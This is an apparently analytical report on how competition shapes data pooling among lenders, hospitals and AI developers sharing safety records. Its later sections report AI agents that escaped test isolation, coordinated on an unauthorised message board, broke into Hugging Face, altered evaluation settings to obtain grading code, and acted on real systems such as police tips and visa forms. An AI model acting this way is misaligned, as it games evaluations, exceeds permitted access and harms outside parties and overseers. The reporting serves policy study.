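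In a laboratory, researchers can set the level of competition. Brown and Zehnder (2008), in *The Emergence of Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, set up an experimental market in which people played lenders and borrowers. Borrowers sometimes moved to a new location, where the local lender didn't know whether they were likely to repay. Lenders could solve this problem by sharing information, but those that competed across locations could lose market power by doing so.

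Lenders shared much more often when they needed information about unfamiliar borrowers. Competition reduced sharing, but Brown and Zehnder judged this effect secondary. In the version they later published, they again reported that stronger competition reduced sharing.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence on cause and effect, because the lenders didn't choose how much competition they faced. It suggests that firms may accept some loss to competitors if they badly need each other's data. But a laboratory market is simple and the stakes are low. In addition, the competition came from the lenders that would receive the information, so the experiment tests only inside competition.

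In *Bank competition, concentration, and credit reporting*, Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz compared countries and found that private credit bureaus were less common where new banks could enter the market easily, presumably because existing banks didn't want to help newcomers. Private bureaus were also less common where a few banks dominated. Large banks have more information than small ones and would lose more by sharing it.

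Some countries have a public credit registry, which banks must join by law. The World Bank's *Credit Reporting under the Shadow of Big Banks*, an article by two of the same authors, reports that neither competition nor concentration was significantly related to whether a country had one. That fits the idea that banks' incentives matter when sharing is voluntary, but it isn't conclusive. Public registries are more common in low- and middle-income countries and private bureaus in high-income ones, so the two groups differ in other ways.

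Once a credit bureau existed, its information was less detailed and less transparent where banks faced little competitive pressure. A protected market could therefore make a pool easier to start but less useful once it is running. An AI safety pool could have the same problem if its members joined but sent only routine records.

The result for dominant banks counts somewhat against the theory. In a country with one or two very large banks, smaller banks face competitors that know far more about borrowers. If that usually led the smaller banks to pool information, private bureaus should be more common in such countries, but they are less common. However, the smaller banks may have been too small to support a bureau without the large ones, or they may have exchanged information less formally. Comparing whole countries isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

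### Hospitals and patient records

When a patient moves between hospitals, a shared record can prevent repeated tests and dangerous mistakes, such as giving the patient a drug they are allergic to. It can also make it easier for the patient to switch hospitals permanently. Miller and Tucker (2014), in *Health information exchange, system size and information silos*, studied how this affected 4,060 US hospitals, mostly using survey data from 2007.

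Of these hospitals, 17 per cent exchanged electronic patient data with hospitals outside their own system (the group of hospitals under the same ownership or management). Among those that belonged to a system, 68 per cent exchanged data within it. Each additional hospital that the system had in the same region raised the chance of exchange within the system by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of exchange with outside hospitals by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

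A hospital with five sister hospitals nearby would therefore be about 3 points less likely to share outside the system than a hospital with none. The difference is modest but noticeable, since only 17 per cent of hospitals share at all. The result held after Miller and Tucker accounted for the hospital's size and state and the age and supplier of its computer system. The number of other hospitals in the region made little or no difference to outside sharing.

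A large hospital system might share less because it can treat most of its patients' problems itself and so has less use for outside records. Miller and Tucker looked for signs that it was also protecting its business. Size reduced outside sharing more at hospitals whose insurance arrangements made it easier for patients to go elsewhere. If large systems shared less only because they had less use for outside records, we might expect those hospitals to share more, since their patients would be more likely to have records at other hospitals. The effect of size was also stronger at specialist hospitals and at those that paid their staff more. Miller and Tucker treat this evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive.

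Competing hospitals in Charleston, South Carolina, were willing to share the records a doctor needed in an emergency as long as their rivals couldn't keep them. In 2011 they set up an exchange that covered only emergency departments. When a patient registered, the system gathered records from the other hospitals into a temporary file. The doctor had four hours to read the file, and the system deleted it when the patient left. According to the exchange's founder, the hospitals didn't want anyone to mine the data or lure patients away.

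That compromise would be harder to apply to AI incident records. A developer that uses a record to fix a fault keeps the benefit after the record is gone, whereas a doctor can treat a patient and then forget the file. A temporary file could still stop a competitor from building up a complete history of another firm's failures.

Miller and Tucker also warn against confusing the ability to share with actual sharing. The US government provided $19 billion to encourage healthcare providers to adopt electronic records. To qualify for the money, a hospital had to test whether its system could exchange clinical information, but it could use a fictional patient for the test. If a law only required AI developers to set up a reporting channel, they could likewise comply without sharing any safety data.

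The study shows that a large potential member may be reluctant to share with smaller competitors. It doesn't show what the smaller competitors do among themselves, because the survey had no question about which other hospitals each one exchanged data with. Small hospitals in a region with a dominant system might have shared more with one another, as Gradwohl and Tennenholtz would predict, but the results wouldn't show it. The data also compare different hospitals at roughly the same time, so they can't show what happens when a system grows. In other data, hospitals with a larger share of their regional market have been more likely to take part in exchanges, so size may not always discourage sharing.

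#### Competition between hospitals in the same market

Lin and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *The relationship between hospital and EHR vendor market dynamics*, measured competition more directly. They divided 4,523 US hospitals into 469 local markets, using data mainly from 2014. They checked whether each market had a health information organisation, a third party that runs a record exchange open to hospitals throughout an area. They found one in 298 markets (64 per cent), and on average 47 per cent of the hospitals in those markets took part.

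Highly competitive markets were 25 percentage points less likely to have such an exchange than non-competitive ones, after adjusting for other differences. Where an exchange existed, participation was about 10 points lower in highly competitive markets, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In the raw figures, however, exchanges were more common in competitive markets: 76 per cent of the highly competitive markets had one, compared with 47 per cent of the non-competitive ones. Competitive markets usually have more hospitals, and markets with more hospitals are more likely to have an exchange, perhaps because patients' records are scattered across more places. Competition appears to discourage exchanges only when markets with similar numbers of hospitals are compared.

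Lin and Adler-Milstein measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares. Five hospitals of equal size give a score of 0.20, which they class as highly competitive. If one of the five has 80 per cent of the beds and the others have 5 per cent each, the score is 0.65, which they class as non-competitive. So when the number of hospitals is held fixed, less competition often means that one hospital or system dominates.

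On this reading, exchanges were more common in markets with a dominant hospital system. That would fit the theory if smaller hospitals had set up the exchanges to compete with the dominant system. But the dominant system may have set up the exchange itself, or joined because its smaller neighbours posed little threat. The study measures how many hospitals took part, not which ones, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The result is also the opposite of the one in the banking comparison, where private bureaus were less common if a few banks dominated.

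The way Lin and Adler-Milstein drew the markets adds to the uncertainty. They divided each larger region into the part that had an exchange and the part that didn't, and treated each as a separate market, so the presence of an exchange helped determine which hospitals counted as competitors. This could have created or hidden part of the relationship they were trying to measure.

They also looked at Epic, which supplies record software and runs its own network for its customers. Markets where hospitals using Epic had at least half of the beds were 14 percentage points more likely to have an open exchange. The researchers had expected the opposite, because those hospitals already had a way to share. Perhaps hospitals outside Epic's network wanted a pool of their own to keep up with those inside it. That would resemble firms pooling data to compete with a rival that holds more, but hospitals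 could belong to both networks, and the data don't show who started the open exchanges.

Competition may affect sharing through costs and technology as well as through fear of losing patients. According to *Do Market Characteristics Matter?*, which also studies hospital exchange, competition pushes hospitals to cut costs, which could encourage them to share, but differences between their computer systems may then make sharing difficult. The paper suggests this could explain why an earlier study found no significant effect of competition.

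### How strong is the evidence?

Testing the theory requires comparing small firms that face a data-rich outsider with similar firms that don't, and none of these studies does this. The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each case shows the effect of competition on sharing, not about the quality of the research.

| Case | Measure | Direction | Source of competition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
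| Self-driving cars: Sandhaus and colleagues | 12 interviews in one competitive industry | Interviewees give competition as a reason to withhold data | Inside | Weak |
| Aviation and cyber insurance: *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Examples of working pools | Unknown | Unclear | Very weak |
| Lenders deciding when to join a bureau: Liberti and colleagues | Joining dates of 218 lenders | Existing competition speeds joining; an advantage to protect delays it | Inside | Moderate |
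| Lenders still outside the bureau: Liberti and colleagues | Borrowers lost and joining dates as the bureau grows | Raises sharing | A data-rich pool that they can join | Moderate, but indirect |
| Laboratory lenders: Brown and Zehnder | Sharing under different levels of competition | Lowers sharing, as a secondary effect | Inside | Strong on cause, but artificial |
| Banks across countries: Bruhn and colleagues | Whether a private bureau exists | Lower with easy entry, and lower with dominant banks | Mixed | Weak |
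| Hospital systems: Miller and Tucker | Record exchange at 4,060 hospitals | Larger systems share less with outsiders | Inside | Moderate |
| Hospital markets: Lin and Adler-Milstein | Open exchanges in 469 markets | Fewer exchanges with more competition; effect on participation unclear | Mixed | Weak |

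## Have AI developers shared more safety data as competition grew?

AI developers have more ways to share safety data than in 2023, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have used one of them to exchange jailbreaks and other records. Nobody has published how much they exchanged, so we can't tell whether the amount rose as competition grew.

The competition is easier to see. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the United States had at least five frontier AI labs and that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). But over the same years, AI systems also became more dangerous, governments began asking for incident reports, and developers started to worry about competition law. Any of these could have changed how much safety data developers share.

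### What developers exchanged and what they promised

| Date | What happened | Did safety data reach a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | Sixteen companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks | Unknown |
| March 2025 | Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange safety data | Yes, by February 2026 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models | Yes |
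| April 2026 | Bloomberg reported an exchange about Chinese copying of US models | Yes, though mainly to protect sales |
| Summer and autumn 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic published accounts of incidents | Yes, and everyone else too |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned a standards body | No, only a plan |
| September 2026 | Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No, and no term requires it |

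Seven companies signed the White House's eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In the July 2023 version, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they didn't cover a developer that stayed just behind the leaders. The White House set up no way to check what the companies did.

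Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no tests. The average score was 53 per cent, with Apple lowest at 13 per cent and OpenAI highest at 83 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

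The overall scores are a poor measure of sharing. Only four of the 30 tests concern it: whether a company shares information with other companies, shares it with governments, has a forum or other mechanism for sharing, and whether that mechanism passes on information about risks. A company could fail all four and still score 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, so a confidential exchange didn't count unless a company announced it. The Forum's six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the effect of membership on the scores can't be separated from that of signing early.

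The Frontier Model Forum's agreement came in March 2025, 20 months after the first White House commitments. The Forum ran the exchange as a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon is in this pool, although Gradwohl and Tennenholtz used its name for the competitor left outside.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, which is the best evidence that competing AI developers have pooled safety data. The Forum says the exchange also helped it build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. But it hasn't published how many records members exchanged, which members sent them, or how many faults the records helped fix.

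The agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The Forum reports that members shared the information the agreement covers, but none of its examples is a capability finding. That would fit Ding's model, in which developers hesitate to share records that reveal their progress. It is weak evidence, though, because the Forum would probably keep such a finding out of a public update.

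The agreement deliberately covers only risks that could harm society on a large scale, so the log of false refund advice in the opening example would probably fall outside it. The commercial models best fit everyday failures like that one, and we can learn little about such failures from the Forum's pilot.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tried a more direct exchange in 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. The exchange produced new red-team data, and each company learned how its models performed on tests it hadn't designed. But neither company shared its incident log, and other developers could read the results without contributing anything.

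In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers and training on them. This information describes signs of misuse, which competitors have less reason to withhold than other safety data. It only partly counts as safety data, because blocking copying mainly protects a developer's sales.

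Several developers have also described incidents in public. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models also reached outside the test environment. Any competitor can read these public accounts without sharing data in return, including data-rich competitors outside the Forum.

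### Plans for a standards body

The companies' plans became more ambitious in September 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing on 12 September. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

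Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

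Those auditors could help find what a member has left out of its reports, which an ordinary industry body can't do. But the companies haven't explained what powers the body would have for enforcing its standards. It's also unclear whether reports would go only to the body's staff or to competing members as well. If competitors never see the reports or the lessons from them, the body could improve oversight without creating a pool of safety data.

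The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has even less to do with sharing safety data. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. None of these terms requires a company to give its incident records or red-team data to another. Gan points out that the accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

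The accord and the Forum also have different members. Amazon and Microsoft take part in the Forum's exchange but aren't among the accord's six corporate signatories, while xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't in the Forum's pilot. The companies could use their regular meetings to exchange safety data, but the accord doesn't require them to.

Other ratings from 2025 show how much freedom companies' safety policies leave them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

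These grades cover risk management as a whole, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company refuses to share safety data. But some of the weaknesses would affect a data pool. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so their policies offer little assurance that anyone independent checks what goes into an incident log. Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and a promise to share safety data would be just as hard to check if it were worded that vaguely.

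### What became known about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

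Any developer that runs similar tests could use this information. For example, it could check whether its own agents can contact one another, or store scoring details where the agents can't reach them. A pool should therefore pass on safety data like that from the break-in quickly.

Reporting laws did little to make developers share safety data. Californian officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry.

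The details came instead from voluntary investigations by OpenAI and others. GovAI found that these produced concrete lessons but were too narrow to answer some important questions. It also notes that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that AI agents had breached.

OpenAI would have gained little by hiding the break-in, because Hugging Face could have revealed it. An incident that nobody outside would have noticed is a better test of a developer's openness, and OpenAI disclosed one of those too. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), the company says that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

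This counts somewhat against the prediction that firms will hide whatever outsiders can't see. But OpenAI probably had less to lose than usual, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already damaged its reputation. A company with no public scandal might hide the same record.

Developers may also have become more cautious since then. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Other developers now know that an incident too minor for mandatory reporting can still lead to a lawsuit by the state. An internal account of what went wrong could become evidence in such a case.

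### Has rising danger made developers share more?

Developers may be sharing more because they have more to fear from an accident that would hurt all of them. The timing of the September talks fits this explanation. Lehane said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for "several weeks," which means the work began after the July break-in, and probably around the time METR published its findings. But the Forum's members signed their agreement more than a year before the break-in, so the incidents of 2026 can't explain why they signed. They may have been worried about future dangers, such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

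Rising danger also makes it harder to measure developers' willingness to share safety data. Suppose developers have 10 serious incidents in one year and disclose 5, then have 40 the next year and disclose 10. Disclosures double, but the fraction disclosed falls from a half to a quarter. The recent run of public accounts could therefore reflect more incidents rather than more openness, and nobody knows how many incidents developers didn't disclose.

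Developers also can't share an incident before they notice it. One of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

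Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had told it to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form. Anthropic didn't discover this until late September. If a competitor had already reported a similar fault, Anthropic might have looked for it and prevented the August applications. This is speculation, but it illustrates how pooled safety data could help a developer find incidents in its own logs.

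### Have legal duties made a difference?

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded to Anthropic's incidents by saying that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, which calls this duty "not optional" but doesn't say how the government would enforce it or what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

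The task force's demand can't have caused the disclosure that prompted it, because Anthropic contacted the State Department the day before the task force issued its statement. Companies may have expected a rule like this, since several proposals were already before Congress, but the public record doesn't show whether that influenced Anthropic.

The demand also differs from a pool in who would receive the information. The task force told Anthropic to be open with the public and with the organisations its models had affected, and it told all companies to cooperate with law enforcement. It didn't ask any company to send technical records to competitors. A competitor would learn only what was made public, which might leave out the details it needed to fix the same fault.

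At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

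The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance covers cases in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to, even if this affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer explains that it also creates channels for reporting near misses to the agencies. A developer can report a near miss that no law requires it to disclose, but it has to trust the government with the record.

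That trust may be hard to build. Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company for the same reasons it is useful to safety researchers. It can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The Forum argues that companies will also share less with one another if joining an exchange creates new duties to report to regulators.

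The Forum and GovAI draw different conclusions from these risks. The Forum wants to leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, while GovAI wants to require companies to report them and proposes testing legal protection for those that report early and honestly. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in the answer. But it is still reasonable to worry that mandatory reporting could lead companies to record less.

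Whether competitors learn more from mandatory reporting than from voluntary sharing depends on how many near misses developers still record and how much the government passes on. Suppose, for example, that a developer records 100 near misses a year and voluntarily shares 30 with competitors. Under a mandatory rule, it must report every near miss it records, and the government passes on the lessons from half of them. Competitors learn more under the mandatory rule if the developer still records more than 60 near misses, and less if it records fewer than 60. If the government passes nothing on, they learn nothing from the reports.

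GovAI recognises this last problem and recommends reporting rules that ensure lessons reach the whole industry. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules ensured this for the Hugging Face break-in. Legal duties may have increased reporting to governments, but they don't explain the exchanges between competitors well.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary clearinghouse for companies to coordinate on finding and patching software vulnerabilities, according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An AI developer could use it to report a flaw that its model had found in someone else's software. Records of the model's own misbehaviour are a different kind of data, which the developer has more reason to hide.

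### Does competition law hold developers back?

Competition authorities have good reason to watch rivals that exchange information. Firms can share safety data to improve their products without colluding, but a meeting about jailbreaks could turn into a conversation about prices or release dates.

Developers disagree about how serious the legal risk is. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one. By then, the Forum's members had been exchanging data for up to 18 months without a waiver, using legal arrangements that the Forum designed to comply with antitrust rules. So competition law doesn't prevent all sharing, although it may still make lawyers cautious about what they approve.

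On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The complaint is about slowing down, not sharing safety data. The difference matters because customers may lose out if competitors agree to delay better products, but they usually benefit if a competitor fixes a dangerous fault.

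Gan similarly distinguishes agreements on safety standards from agreements on prices or output. Under US Department of Justice guidance, officials judge qualifying research ventures and standards work case by case, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the White House Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A company could probably find a lawful way to share safety data, but it couldn't be certain in advance that a court would agree.

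Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill to reduce that uncertainty. It would give AI companies a limited exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

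An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. These are opinions, so they can't show how much more developers would share under clearer rules.

Antitrust risk could help explain why developers share so little safety data, but not why they began to share more, since the lawsuit gave them a new reason for caution just as their plans to share were growing. The risk also gives a respectable excuse to any company that would rather keep its records private.

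### Has outside competition made developers share more?

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's theory applies only if a competitor outside the pool holds more data than the pool's members. Such a competitor is hard to find among AI developers, partly because nobody publishes the size of their incident logs. User numbers are a rough guide to who has more data, since a company with more users will usually run into more failures, but a small company that tests its models thoroughly could have better red-team data than a large one.

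| Possible data-rich rival | Is it outside the pool? | Does it hold more safety data? |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum member with the most users | No | Probably more than the other members |
| xAI | Yes | Unknown |
| Chinese developers | Yes | Unknown |
| The Forum's members together, from a smaller developer's point of view | Yes | Probably |

The developers most likely to have large logs, such as OpenAI and Google, are members of the Forum. This seems to differ from Tsoy and Konstantinov's open treaty, in which the firms with the most data stay out. One possible reason is that Forum members exchange only narrow categories of records and may use them only for safety and security, so a data-rich member can join without giving up much of its lead. PayNet is another precedent, since large lenders joined it early.

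Chinese developers are the clearest competitors outside the pool, and the reported exchange about copying was aimed at them. But here the pool's members have something the outsiders want to copy, which is the reverse of the case where an outside rival holds more data.

This exchange is more like the earlier example of attackers who look for the most vulnerable firm. If OpenAI blocks a group that is copying its model, the group can move on to Anthropic or Google. The companies can protect themselves better by sharing the signs that identify the group, and none loses customers to the others by doing so. They therefore have a reason to cooperate even if every Chinese developer holds less safety data than they do.

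For smaller developers outside the Forum, the Forum may be the data-rich rival. Its members can learn about jailbreaks from one another, while an outsider has to discover the same attacks itself or wait for a public account. Lenders outside PayNet were in a similar position, and they joined sooner when PayNet had more members in their markets.

The Forum plans to test its exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. Smaller developers might join in response to the members' advantage, because a large customer expects it, or to influence future standards, so their decision alone wouldn't show that competition was the cause.

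Competition between the Forum's members could discourage them from sharing safety data. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear a competitive disadvantage. Developers may therefore have expanded the exchanges least likely to disadvantage them while keeping more revealing records private. The number of channels could increase in this way even if the most useful incident reports never reached a competitor.

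None of these studies isolates the effect of competition on sharing between AI developers. Wang and colleagues compare companies' public conduct up to the end of 2024 but don't measure how much competition each one faced. Stelling and colleagues grade written policies. Gan models competition directly and finds that each lab speeds up its research when there are more labs, but the labs in the model don't choose whether to exchange incident records.

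The order of events also doesn't show whether competition affected how much safety data developers shared, because so much happened at once. Between July and October 2026, developers suffered a major incident, began planning a standards body, signed an accord, faced an antitrust lawsuit and received a government demand for disclosure, all while competing to release better models.
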